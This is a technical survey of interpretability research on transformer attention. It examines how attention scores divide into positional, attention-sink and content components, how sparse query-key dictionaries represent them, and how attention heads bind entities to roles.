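The most direct evidence that content dominates comes from image models. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (January 2026) builds on Song and Zhong's method and applies it to two 12-layer models, ViT-B/16, which was trained on labelled images, and DINOv2-B/14, which was trained without labels. The analysis uses 5,000 ImageNet images.

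The method first writes each patch's vector as a global mean, a positional effect and a content residual. Unlike Song and Zhong's version, it has no separate effect for the image as a whole, so everything specific to an image counts as content. It then applies a singular value decomposition to the matrix that combines queries and keys:

$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_m \sigma_m\, u_m v_m^\top.$$

Each $m$ is a mode, a separate channel through which a query can match a key. The direction $u_m$ applies to the query side, $v_m$ to the key side, and $\sigma_m$ is the strength of the match. For every mode, the researchers compute how much each combination of factors contributes. They call the squared size of this contribution its energy:

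$$E_m^{ab} = \lVert (a^\top u_m)\,\sigma_m\,(b^\top v_m)\rVert^2,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are factors such as position and content.

In both models, content-with-content and content-with-position interactions together account for most of the energy, especially in deeper layers. DINOv2 has more content-with-position energy than the labelled model in every layer and spreads its energy over more modes. The paper plots the shares for each layer but does not give percentages. It also finds that heads and individual modes tend to specialise, and that some match mostly content, some mostly position, and some both.

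To check the separation, the researchers trained linear classifiers to identify a patch's position from its vector. Given the full vectors, the classifiers were nearly perfect in the early layers but only about 20% accurate in the deepest layers. Given only the content residual, they did no better than chance.

This last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because subtracting the positional effect gives every position the same average vector, so the residual's coordinates can't improve the predictions of a linear classifier of the kind they trained. The content residual can still depend on position in other ways. For instance, patches at the edge of an image might vary less than patches in the middle, and this difference would count as content.

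Energy also differs from variance in two ways that affect what the result means for attention. If one mode adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, the score stays the same, but the two modes have a combined energy of 50. Energy also includes products with the global mean, some of which are constant across a row and cancel in the softmax. For example, the product of content at the query and the global mean at the key has energy but leaves the attention pattern unchanged. The study reports products with the global mean separately, as a "layer effect".

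The result can't be extended to language models with a BOS token. BOS has the same vector in every text, so the analysis of variance would split that vector between the global mean and the positional effect, leaving a content residual of exactly zero. It would count the sink as positional even in Mistral 7B, where the sink depends on the BOS token itself.

The interaction term is also harder to interpret when the query controls the attention sink. If a query feature meaning "an answer comes next" lowers the score of BOS, the method would record an interaction between the query's content and the key's position. In an image model, such an interaction may mean that the model looks for a dog's ear above its face, but here it could simply mean that the head switches on, moving attention from BOS to other tokens.

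The positional part also differs between these image models and rotary language models. Every image has the same grid of patches, and each patch can attend to all the others. The image models add learned position vectors at the input, and averaging over images can recover what remains of them later. A rotary language model instead applies position inside each head, after the point where the method computes its averages. Its scores would still depend on distance even if its residual stream contained no position information.

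### What researchers have measured in language models

There seems to be no published study that divides the variance of individual heads' scores in a language model into sink, position and content. The closest measurements use other quantities:

| Study | Model and heads | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamoda and colleagues | GPT-2 small, first layer, heads 1 and 7 | Change in the pattern when one term is missing | Token and position terms both matter |
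| Han and Ji | A Llama 3.2 model, various layers and heads | Correlation of a sum of distance and key terms with the scores | 0.947 |
| Urrutia and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, all 512 heads | Whether scores move with the keys | Mostly symbolic |
| Ji and colleagues | Pythia-1B, layer 14, head 1 | Largest weight on the right bracket, using part of the score | 15.27% unrotated, 0.041% rotated |
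| *Attention Mean Fields* | GPT-2 small, three early heads | Output variation explained by the amount of attention on BOS | 23–41% |

Kamoda and colleagues come closest to a full list of terms. In the first layer of GPT-2, after dropping what is constant across the row, the score has six parts:

$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\,s_{ij} = \frac{e_{t_i}^\top W e_{t_j} + p_i^\top W p_j + p_i^\top W e_{t_j} + e_{t_i}^\top W p_j}{\sigma_i\sigma_j} + \frac{b^\top e_{t_j} + b^\top p_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

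Here $W = W_Q^\top W_K$, $b = W_K^\top b_Q$ comes from the query bias, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the divisors from the normalisation layer. The researchers removed one part at a time, recomputed the softmax, and compared the result with the original pattern using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

In heads 1 and 7, the token-with-token, position-with-position and both query-bias parts made a large difference. The two parts that pair a position with a token mattered less. This agrees with Gibson's finding that position and content are nearly separate in this layer.

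For a small term $t$, the KL divergence is about half the term's variance when one weights each key by its attention:

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac12 \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(t_j - \bar t)^2, \qquad \bar t = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,t_j.$$

Differences among keys that get no attention therefore hardly count, which removes much of the irrelevant variance but does not solve the problem with BOS. In the ten-key example, removing the sink term gives a divergence of 2.87, and removing the content term gives 0.01. Leaving out BOS and renormalising the remaining weights raises the content term's figure to 0.31.

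This is less of a concern for the GPT-2 result. The first token gets a high score in that layer because its position vector has an unusually large variance, but late in a long text the nearby tokens score higher, so the softmax gives the first token little weight.

The two heads also show how much the balance can vary within one layer. In head 7, the two purely positional parts roughly predict the attention that Kamoda and colleagues observed at position 500 in real texts. In head 1, these parts predict that the current token will attend mainly to itself, but the observed pattern differs. The researchers attribute the difference to the token-with-token part, which ranges from −47 to 127 before scaling and is largest when the two tokens are identical. The position-with-position part stays roughly between −40 and 0.

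Head 7 matches content despite its strong positional preference. Its token-with-token part links "iens" to "sap", two pieces of "sapiens", and is generally high for pairs that often occur together. Its query bias also favours rare tokens over common ones. The rank correlation between this part of the score and token frequency is −0.68, compared with −0.31 in head 1.

### What a good fit leaves open

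Han and Ji's experiment could provide separate shares for distance and content, at least for a fixed query. Their scores for every key at every distance form a complete table like the one in the crop experiment. With $a_d$ as the average score at distance $d$ and $b_j$ as the average score of key $j$, the variance divides without any covariance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(s_{dj}) = \operatorname{Var}(a_d) + \operatorname{Var}(b_j) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{interaction}).$$

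Distance and content together explain about 90% of the variance, but Han and Ji do not report their shares separately. A head with 85% from distance and 5% from content would give the same figure as one with the reverse.

In an actual text, each key is at only one distance from the query, so a single row is not enough to separate the effects of key and distance. Shares computed from the full table would describe what the head could do across all combinations of key and distance, some of which may never matter in practice.

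Their theoretical result has a related limitation. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score approaches the sum of a distance part and a content part, and that the error becomes small relative to whichever part has the larger range. The smaller part may therefore be inaccurate even when the overall fit is good. For example, if distance can change a score by 40 points and content by 2, an error of 1 point is small compared with 40 but could cancel half the content effect.

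Urrutia and colleagues report results for every head in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but these results also depend on the prompt. Symbolic behaviour predominated across the model's 16 layers when the relevant block of text came first. When the researchers moved that block through nine positions, the scores changed with its position, as they did in Gemma.

The balance can also change during training. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* replaces each head's attention with averages over a large collection of texts, based only on token types. Early in training, this substitution left the loss unchanged in Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. It began to raise the loss around the time induction heads appeared, and the gap then widened.

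These averages depend on which tokens are present, so they are a kind of content, but they contain no information specific to the text. The average for "Z" would be the same whether the box held the jam or the hat. A large content share could therefore reflect a general tendency to attend to certain words and have little to do with binding.

The jam prompt has 24 tokens without BOS. If a head adds 4 points to both labels because they are capital letters, and 1 more point to "Z" because it goes with the jam, all the variance comes from the content term. The preference for capital letters accounts for 78% of it, the extra point for "Z" (the binding term) accounts for 2.5%, and the rest is covariance. But only the binding term separates the two labels, giving "Z" 73% of the attention they receive together.

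## What do sparse query-key dictionaries learn when these terms are present?

The feature pairs discussed so far come from autoencoders trained to reconstruct the residual stream, whether or not any attention head uses what they reconstruct. An alternative is to train a dictionary on attention itself. Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, did this for GPT-2 small and needed surprisingly few features. But the attention pattern also reflects the distance between tokens and the attention sink, so a dictionary trained on it has to represent these too, and the method does not separate them from content.

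### Two dictionaries and a mask

Separate dictionaries for a head's query and key vectors would not show which query features matter to which key features. They would also spend features on pattern-irrelevant variance. Wynroe and Sharkey therefore train two dictionaries together, one for queries and one for keys. Each reads the normalised residual stream at a layer, computes a few active features, and adds up their vectors to approximate the queries or keys of all twelve heads. If $u_{f,i}$ is the activation of query feature $f$ at position $i$, and $w_{g,j}$ is the activation of key feature $g$ at position $j$, the approximations for head $h$ are

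$$\hat q_i^{\,h} = \sum_f u_{f,i}\,D_f^{\,h} + \text{bias}, \qquad \hat k_j^{\,h} = \sum_g w_{g,j}\,C_g^{\,h} + \text{bias}.$$

The main training loss is the KL divergence between the model's own attention pattern and the pattern that the reconstructed queries and keys produce. It does not compare the reconstructed vectors with the true ones. A penalty on the activations keeps the number of active features small. This penalty is lower for one activation of 4 than for four activations of 1.

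The attention pattern alone does not determine the query and key vectors, because rotating them all identically leaves their dot products unchanged. Two extra loss terms prevent such rotations by pairing reconstructed keys with true queries and reconstructed queries with true keys. In the post's comments, the researchers say training also converges without these terms, but more slowly and to a slightly worse result.

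The second step looks for the pairs that matter. In each head, the dot product of the two features' vectors gives a fixed number, $M_{fg}^h$, for every pair. The researchers multiply it by a learned mask, $m_{fg}^h$, which starts at one:

$$\hat s_{ij}^{\,h} = \sum_{f,g} u_{f,i}\; m_{fg}^h\, M_{fg}^h\; w_{g,j} + \text{bias term}.$$

They then train the mask to preserve the attention pattern while a second penalty pushes its entries towards zero. The bias term pairs the query dictionary's bias with the key features, so it gives some keys higher scores than others whatever the query.

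Wynroe and Sharkey give two reasons for using the mask instead of the simpler method of picking the pairs with the largest $M$. First, $M$ is calculated as if both features had unit size, when one may usually be much stronger or weaker. Second, $M$ doesn't take into account whether the features ever occur in the same text, and in the right order. The model may even store two features close together because they never occur together and their overlap therefore does no harm. For example, a query feature for Russian prose and a key feature for Java code could have a large $M$ that almost never affects attention.

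### What survives the mask

Wynroe and Sharkey trained dictionaries with 2,400 features on each side for layers 2, 6 and 10, counting from zero. Between 14 and 20 features were active per token on each side. Most of the others were dead, which means that they were never active:

| Features still in use | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query side | 144 | 157 | 270 |
| Key side | 524 | 256 | 466 |

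Two dictionaries of this size have about 69 million pair entries across twelve heads. The mask removed more than 99.9% of them, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000. Dead features inflate this percentage. In layer 10, only about 2% of the pairs consist of two live features, so removing the other 98% had no effect. Among pairs of live features, the researchers estimate that the mask removed 80 to 90%.

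The reconstructed patterns preserved almost all of the model's performance at predicting text. This is a lenient test, because even removing a layer's attention pattern reduces that performance comparatively little.

Some of the surviving pairs are easy to understand. In layer 10, a query feature for months pairs with a key feature for numbers, which could help complete a date. A standard task uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". In two heads that earlier work had linked to this task, a key feature for names accounted for much of the attention to names. It paired with one query feature for prepositions and conjunctions and another for titles.

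These pairs explain why a head attends to names, but not why it would prefer "Mary" to "John", since the name feature can be active on both. The name feature is also strongest on the last token of multi-token names. Wynroe and Sharkey suspect previous-token structure may be involved. They could not interpret many of the other features and pairs.

### A dense feature that points to BOS

Dictionary methods assume each feature is rarely active, but the query-key features were active considerably more often than those of ordinary autoencoders for the same layers. This is partly because only 144 to 270 query features were live. With 14 to 20 features active per token, the average live query feature must be active on 5 to 14% of tokens.

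The purpose of some of the densest query features was not clear from the texts that most activated them. For one of these features, the masked pairs were more informative, because one of its strongest partners was a key feature that affects several heads and is active only on BOS. The query feature therefore raises the score of BOS, and Wynroe and Sharkey interpret it as a flag that turns heads off by directing their attention to the sink.

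This is some evidence that the pull of the sink depends on the query. If a constant pull towards BOS were enough to reproduce the patterns, training should have put it in the bias, because a bias adds nothing to the sparsity penalty, while a dense feature adds to it at every token where it is active. However, the researchers did not hold the feature at its average to see whether the pattern changed. They also describe their training as probably suboptimal, so it may have failed to make full use of the bias.

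The key-side BOS feature may represent the first position, which the sink in GPT-2 small mainly depends on, rather than the BOS token. If BOS nearly always comes first in the training texts, a feature for the token and a feature for the position would be active in the same places. Putting a different token first would show which one the dictionary has learned.

Training on the attention pattern also lets the sink strongly influence what the dictionary learns. In the earlier example with ten keys, removing the sink term produced a far larger KL divergence than removing the content term. A dictionary trained to minimise this divergence therefore reduces its loss much more by reproducing the sink than by identifying the right entity, even if the head copies almost nothing from BOS.

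### Features that mix position and meaning

GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream, and the bilinear method has no separate term for position. If a head attends more to nearby tokens, the dictionary can only represent this through its features. A commenter on Wynroe and Sharkey's post worried that these features would mix position with meaning and become harder to interpret.

The reader proposed measuring how much of each feature's variance position explains. For a query feature $f$, this share is

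$$\eta_f^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_i\big(\bar u_f(i)\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(u_{f,i})},$$

where $\bar u_f(i)$ is the feature's average activation at position $i$ over many texts. Shares close to either 0% or 100% would satisfy the reader that position and meaning are in separate features. There seems to be no published study that has run this test on a query-key dictionary.

The test could also miss the problem. Suppose that 10% of tokens are capital letters, and a feature has activation 1 on capital letters in the first half of the text and 0 everywhere else. This feature completely mixes position and meaning, but its average activation is 0.1 in the first half and 0 in the second, so position explains only about 5% of its variance (0.0025 out of 0.0475). Among capital letters alone, position explains all of the variance, so one should also run the test within each kind of token.

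Two studies of ordinary autoencoders come close to this test. *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, a 2024 post, examines an autoencoder trained on activations at the start of GPT-2 small and finds only about 50 positional features among 24,000. Each feature's activation peaks at some position and falls off on either side. Position is easiest to separate from content at this point in the model, because no layer has yet processed the sum of the token embedding and the position vector.

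Even a clean separation can make a simple preference look complicated. With 50 positional features on each side, a head that prefers nearby tokens would need dozens of feature pairs, each matching a query position with nearby key positions, whereas a positional kernel describes the preference with a single curve. The reader also expected that turning position into features would hurt interpretability even if the features were pure, and recommended treating position separately.

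*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) identifies features that track how far a token is from the start of the text, the paragraph or the sentence. In that paper, a feature counts as positional if the rank correlation between its activation and position is above 0.4 or below −0.4. A correlation of 0.4 corresponds to only 16% of the variance in ranks, so position may explain only a small part of a positional feature's activation.

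Features for position within the sentence or paragraph are prominent before layer 10, while those for position within the text occur throughout the model. Adding artificial line breaks did not affect the paragraph features, which suggests that they follow breaks in meaning. These features are positional, but the model must use content to determine where a paragraph starts. Some mixing of position and content may therefore come from the model and not from a poorly trained dictionary.

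Position is hard to treat separately in rotary models, even though they do not add it to the residual stream. Rotation makes the contribution of each query-key feature pair change with the distance between tokens, and a mask with one entry per pair cannot express this.

Another suggestion in the same discussion is to run the model twice with randomly shifted positions and train the features from one run to predict those from the other. This would remove absolute position from the features, and a separate term in the dictionary could represent relative position. Previous-token features such as "token after 'Mary'" would remain, because a shift does not change which token follows which. The sink in GPT-2 would probably disappear, since no token would have the first position vector. BOS would have to stay at its original position to keep the model's behaviour intact.

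### Turning pairs into rules

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) try to express feature pairs as readable rules. The basic form is the skip-gram rule. For example, "[If] ... [then]" predicts that a particular feature of a head's output will be active when the current token is "then" and "If" occurred earlier.

The method trains an autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 small and takes its input features from an existing autoencoder with 24,576 features. That allows about 600 million pairs of query and key features. To narrow these down, it keeps the 100 key features whose values contribute most to a given output feature. It pairs each of them with the 100 query features that have the highest attention weight, then ranks the resulting 10,000 pairs.

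About 100 skip-gram rules describe most of the output features well. The fit tends to be worse in later layers, which also need more rules. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the underlying autoencoder features may be part of the reason.

Positional features appear even in the simplest example, an output feature in the first layer that is active when "then" follows "If". The query-key pair for these two tokens ranks highest. Another key feature in the list, for "Both", has three top query features, two of which are labelled "pos69" and "pos81", presumably for positions 69 and 81. But the evaluation texts were only 64 tokens long, so neither positional feature could reach its peak activation. These two features rank high because of their weights, although they probably had little effect on attention in these texts.

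Friedman and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case in which position cancels a content pair. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the pair of "If" and "then" adds 2 points to the score, and a pair of positional features subtracts 3 when "If" is much earlier in the text. The content pair alone would still suggest attention between the two words, but the total would be negative and the rule would fail. They leave describing rules that depend on such a balance to future work.

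Previous-token attention causes a different problem. An output feature might be active whenever the previous token is an adjective. Positional features would then determine where the head attends, and the adjective feature would determine what it copies. Because the search begins with key features that contribute to the output, it would select the adjective feature and look for queries that match it, even though that feature did not cause the head to attend there. The researchers acknowledge that the score and the value can depend on different features.

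A rule can also fail because another token receives more attention. One output feature is active on "com" after "://", as in a web address, but not if the text contains "twitter". The attention weight between "com" and "twitter" is 0.097, compared with 0.079 for "://", and "twitter" contributes slightly negatively to the output. Over a quarter of the features in the first layer have a distractor of this kind. BOS can compete with content in the same way, but the skip-gram rules only require the relevant weights to be positive and set no higher threshold.

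In some heads, the sink may be part of what the head computes. One first-layer feature tends to be more active the more often "games" occurs in the text. A head can count in this way if BOS acts as a sink. If each "games" scores 3 less than BOS and other tokens get negligible attention, one occurrence gets about 5% of the attention and ten get 33% in total. Without BOS, "games" would get all the attention however often it occurred. The researchers cite this construction but do not show that the "games" head works this way. If it does, removing the sink term as a nuisance would also remove the head's ability to count.

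### Simulated attention without text

Liu and Deng look for important features using only the weights. For each head, they score every dictionary feature as a query against all the features as keys, then apply the softmax to each query's scores. They call a feature a key hub if the ten queries that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average. In Gemma-2-9B, 6.15% of features are key hubs, compared with 0.85% in Llama-3.1-8B.

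This simulation omits the bias terms. Leaving out the key bias would be harmless without rotation, but leaving out the query bias removes the differences between keys' scores that are common to all queries. The simulation also leaves out distance, because it computes each pair's score without the rotation that both models use.

The simulation also lacks context. A real text might activate a few hundred features, but here each feature competes with the whole dictionary, which has 16,384 entries for Gemma and 32,768 for Llama. Liu and Deng mention this competition as one possible reason why Llama has fewer specialised features. The simulation doesn't show why a feature is a hub either. The feature could represent something relevant to many queries, or mark a sink that they attend to by default.

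On real text, the hubs do affect attention. Deleting a hub typically changed later tokens' attention to its position 9 to 37 times as much as deleting a comparison feature of similar size. The changes were small in absolute terms, with medians of at most 0.003 per layer, partly because the measure averages over many later tokens. *Attention Feature Tables in Gemma 2 Residual Streams* also ranks feature pairs by weight and ignores the rotation, so its tables cannot show whether a pair works only at certain distances.

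### Sink heads as separate units

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace each attention layer with a much larger set of simple heads, rather than decomposing the scores of existing heads. Each new head writes along only one direction, and only the heads with the largest outputs are active at a given token. The researchers call this Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) and train it to reproduce the original layer's output.

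| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa heads per layer | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | About 6,000 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | About 32,000 | 128 |

In Pythia-160M, some Lorsa heads attend to BOS. Others respond when the previous token is "make", or when it is "can" or "could". One performs induction only for the word "you". Its query features represent the current token, such as "thank", and its key features represent a "you" that follows the same token. About half of the Lorsa heads in this model come mainly from a single original head, and the rest combine several.

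The sink heads are a little surprising, because a Lorsa head with nothing to contribute can be inactive without a sink. To be active, a sink head must copy something from BOS. These heads may therefore capture information that a layer obtains from BOS, such as the signal about the query's position in three early heads of GPT-2 small. They do not isolate the sink's role as a threshold, because every other Lorsa head still applies a softmax to all available tokens, including BOS, so its own scores may contain a threshold too.

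Lorsa simplifies what a head writes more than how it selects tokens. Its heads share query and key matrices in groups of 64 for Pythia and 128 for Llama. When He and colleagues gave these matrices fewer dimensions than the original heads have, performance fell sharply. They suggest that even a single behaviour may need several dimensions to select a token, since an induction head has to match many different previous tokens. Separating the sink heads from the others therefore does not separate distance, standing preferences and content within a head's score.

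### How strong the evidence for each distortion is

The best evidence that dictionaries waste capacity involves variance that does not affect the attention pattern. When Wynroe and Sharkey trained dictionaries to reproduce the query and key vectors, the dictionaries needed about 16,000 features, instead of 2,400, to get comparably good attention patterns. Wynroe and Sharkey did not spend much time on this comparison, so the ratio is only a rough guide. It also does not show how many of the extra features represented position or the sink.

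Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Progress on Attention*, report a similar puzzle from preliminary work at Anthropic. They allowed each query feature to interact with only one key feature. In almost every version, about 1,000 induction features produced nearly all of the net effect, no matter how many features were available. With one head, most of the other features were dead. With several heads, about half of the others raised the scores and half lowered them, so their effects cancelled. They suspect that features with only one query direction and one key direction are too simple to reproduce attention patterns, and they do not link the unused features to position or the sink.

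The evidence on ranking pairs by weight is mixed. Friedman and colleagues compared it with a ranking that uses gradients from a small amount of text to estimate each pair's effect on the output. The gradient ranking found more of the cases in which a feature was active, with fewer pairs, but it also produced more false alarms. Liu and Deng's interventions show that weights can identify features that influence attention. A high rank is a reason to test a pair on real text, but it doesn't prove that the pair matters there.

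| Distortion | What researchers have shown | What remains an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity spent on non-content terms | At least one strong pair in GPT-2 small serves the sink | These terms use a large part of the dictionary |
| Dense features | Query-key features in three layers of GPT-2 small are denser than ordinary ones | The sink explains most of this density |
| Mixed features | Some features in ordinary autoencoders track position within a paragraph | Query-key dictionaries mix position with meaning |
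| Misleading rankings by weight | Positional features rank high in one example whose test texts were too short for them | Positional pairs cancel content pairs that rank high |

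## Can the decomposition still show which entity is bound to which role?

Query-key dictionaries have not shown how a head chooses between "Mary" and "John". Researchers study binding more directly by changing one thing in a prompt, such as the object in the question or the order of the clauses, and looking for the part of the model's vectors that changes with it. They have found binding signals inside single attention heads this way. One of these signals, the order in which a text mentions things, is hard to separate from plain position.

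### Three ways to find the right box

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, ran a model on two prompts, copied the vector at the last token from the second run into the first, and checked how the answer changed. Here is a version of their design with the objects of the jam prompt:

| Place in the list | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First | Jam in Z | Jam in O |
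| Second | Hat in O | Pen in A |
| Third | Pen in A | Hat in Z |
| Fourth | Ball in Q | Ball in Q |
| **Question** | **Where is the ball?** | **Where is the hat?** |

The model normally answers the first prompt with Q. After the copy, it still has the text of the first prompt, but its last vector comes from a question about the hat. If this vector contains the order-ID "third", the answer should change to A. If it contains the lexical signal "hat", the answer should be O, the hat's box in the first prompt. If it contains a reflexive signal, a pointer to the label Z itself, the answer should be Z.

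Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models (2 to 72 billion parameters) on lists of 20 clauses. The order-ID dominated when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the remaining answers came from clauses close to the one it pointed to, so the order-ID still had an effect there, but an imprecise one. Earlier studies had mostly used two or three clauses, where the order-ID alone explains the answers well.

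In the middle of the list, the model relies mainly on the lexical and reflexive signals, and which of them matters more depends on the answer's position in its clause. In the jam prompt, the label comes after the object, so the vector at "Z" can contain information about the jam. If the question were "Which object is in box Z?", the answer would be "jam", and the vector at "jam" cannot contain information about a label that comes later. The model would then rely on a pointer to "jam" that it found at an earlier step.

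To check that this pointer isn't the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the second prompt an answer that did not occur in the first. Copying the vector at the usual layer did not make the model produce that answer, but copying it one layer later did. The earlier vector therefore contains something the model still has to look up in the text.

They then described the answers with a simple formula. If the three signals point to clauses $g_{\text{order}}$, $g_{\text{lex}}$ and $g_{\text{ref}}$, the support for the answer in clause $g$ is

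$$Y_g = w_{\text{order}}\,\mathcal N(g;\, g_{\text{order}}, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf 1[g = g_{\text{lex}}] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf 1[g = g_{\text{ref}}].$$

The order-ID contributes a bell curve, which is wider in the middle of the list. Each of the other two signals supports exactly one clause. The table shows how similar the predicted answers are to those of Gemma 2 2B on a task with three entities per clause, where 1 means identical:

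| Version of the formula | Answer first in clause | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without order-ID | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Order-ID alone, no blur | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| All clauses equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

This formula describes the model's answers, not the scores of any attention head. But both sides of a query-key match appear to contain the signals, because exchanging them at the answer tokens in the list had nearly the same effect as exchanging them at the last token. In Gemma 2 2B, the answer tokens carry the order-ID and the lexical signal in layers 12 to 19 and the reflexive signal in layers 6 to 12.

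The lexical signal also seems to need very little preparation on the query side. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the object named in the question, accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. When they stopped that object from attending to any entity in the list, in any layer, accuracy was still 90%. The word "jam" in the question is therefore enough to form a query for the jam's box. An order-ID can't come from the word alone, because the model has to attend to the list to determine that the jam came first.

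### Contrasting matched and mismatched keys

Copying whole vectors does not show which part of an attention score does the matching. The method of Lee and colleagues, contrastive covariance, looks for this part directly in a head's queries and keys. For each query $q$, one takes a key $k^+$ that matches it in the feature of interest and a key $k^-$ that does not, while keeping everything else the same. Averaging over many examples gives the matrix

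$$\Delta C = \mathbb E[q\,k^{+\top}] - \mathbb E[q\,k^{-\top}].$$

Each entry compares how one query coordinate and one key coordinate vary together in matched and mismatched pairs. Features that are the same in both keys drop out of the difference. A singular value decomposition then splits the matrix into pairs of a query direction $u_m$ and a key direction $v_m$, each with a strength $\sigma_m$:

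$$\Delta C = \sum_m \sigma_m\, u_m v_m^\top.$$

Lee and colleagues estimate the feature's rank, the number of dimensions it needs, by counting how many of the largest singular values are needed for their squares to add up to 99% of the total for all singular values. Unlike an autoencoder, the method needs no training, but the researcher has to know which feature to look for.

The first test of the method used a small attention head that had to find one of 16 items. Each item had two hidden properties, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the query had the same properties as the correct item, but encoded with different matrices. In one version, each property was a list of random signs, such as $(1, -1, 1)$. With three signs, the product of the query's and key's signs in each coordinate of $z_1$ averages 1 for a matched pair and $-1/7$ for a mismatched pair, because a mismatched key can have any of the seven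 other combinations. The difference is the same in all three coordinates, so the method should find rank 3.

It recovered the correct ranks as long as the head had enough dimensions for both properties. The researchers also tested the directions by exchanging the corresponding parts of two keys:

$$\tilde k_a = k_a + VV^\top(k_b - k_a), \qquad \tilde k_b = k_b + VV^\top(k_a - k_b),$$

where the columns of $V$ are the key directions of one property. Doing this for both properties moved all the attention from the correct item to the other one. Exchanging random directions had a smaller effect, except in heads where the two properties filled nearly all the dimensions. There even a random exchange replaces almost the whole key.

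The method fails when the two ranks add up to more than the number of dimensions in the head. The head then compresses the two properties so that parts of $z_1$ interact with parts of $z_2$, and the estimated ranks no longer match the true ones. The heads tested had only 8 or 16 dimensions, so this happened with fairly simple properties. Heads in language models have more dimensions, but they also have to represent an unknown number of features.

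### Order and identity in real heads

Lee and colleagues then looked for binding signals in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. They wrote 3,000 prompts like the jam prompt, each with nine objects in nine boxes, and kept the heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Nine heads passed. The results therefore describe heads that are good at finding the right box, not attention heads in general.

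In both contrasts, the query comes from the last token and the keys come from the box labels:

| Signal | Matched key | Mismatched key | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-ID | Label in the same place as the queried object | Labels in other places | Usually 2 or 3 |
| Lexical | Label of the queried object | The same label after another object has replaced the queried one | Usually 9 or 10 |

For the order-ID, the researchers kept the queried object the same in every prompt but varied its place in the list. For the lexical signal, they copied each prompt and replaced one object throughout, such as "jam" with "pen". The ranks levelled off once the prompts contained enough objects, so they do not just reflect the number of objects.

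On 1,000 new prompts, swapping either the order-ID parts or the lexical parts of two labels' keys moved some of the attention from the correct box to the other one. Swapping both moved most of it, and swapping random directions of the same rank had almost no effect. A decomposed score can therefore show which object goes with which box, at least in heads like these and for signals that are already known.

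Lee and colleagues split the query into an order-ID part, a lexical part and a remainder to find out how much of a score the two signals explain. Multiplying each part by the key splits the score in the same way. In the one prompt they show, the lexical part is larger than the order-ID part, and some of the score remains unexplained. They note that the lexical part may be larger because it has more dimensions. The split also shows partial errors that aren't visible in the attention pattern. The order-ID part gives some support to one wrong box, and the lexical part gives some to another.

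The size of the unexplained part is hard to interpret because anything it adds equally to all nine labels cancels in the softmax. It could make up most of the correct label's score even if the two binding signals alone determine which box scores highest.

### What the contrast removes

Although the name suggests otherwise, Lee and colleagues don't subtract the average query and key before multiplying. With $\mu_q$ for the average query, and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ for the average matched and mismatched keys, the matrix is

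$$\Delta C = \big[\operatorname{Cov}(q,k^+) - \operatorname{Cov}(q,k^-)\big] + \mu_q(\mu_+ - \mu_-)^\top.$$

The bracket contains the quantity we want, which is how the key varies with the query. The last term, the mean gap, can be large even if the head doesn't use the query. It is zero in the small test head because the hidden properties average to zero, as the derivation assumes. In real heads, queries and keys often cluster far from zero. The plots of the order-ID directions also suggest this, because their main axis separates all the keys from all the queries, which couldn't happen if both averages were zero.

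Suppose a head always gives the later of two labels 2 points and the earlier one none. If half the questions ask about the later object, matched and mismatched labels both average 1 point, and the contrast is zero. If three quarters of the questions ask about it, matched labels average 1.5 points and mismatched ones 0.5. The contrast is then 1 point, even though the head never computes a match. A positional kernel cancels only if the matched and mismatched keys contain each position equally often.

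Lee and colleagues' order contrast meets this condition if their shuffling puts the queried object in each place about equally often. The sink doesn't affect the contrast, because all the keys come from box labels and none from BOS. For the same reason, the method can't show how high the labels must score to compete with BOS.

But a lexical signal can enter the order contrast. If every question is about the jam, the matched key always belongs to the jam's box and the mismatched keys never do. The gap between the average keys then includes the trace of the jam, and the average query includes the request for it. Their product has rank one, so one of the two or three dimensions of the order-ID could be lexical. The tests on new prompts partly guard against this. Their questions are about objects that the researchers did not query when building the contrast, so a direction specific to the jam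 should have little effect.

The lexical contrast is better controlled. "Z" has the same position, preceding token and place in the list whether the clause contains "jam" or "pen". If both words are one token long, a positional kernel and previous-token structure affect both keys equally. A mean gap remains only if the original objects differ systematically from their replacements, for instance because the head gives food words higher scores than stationery words.

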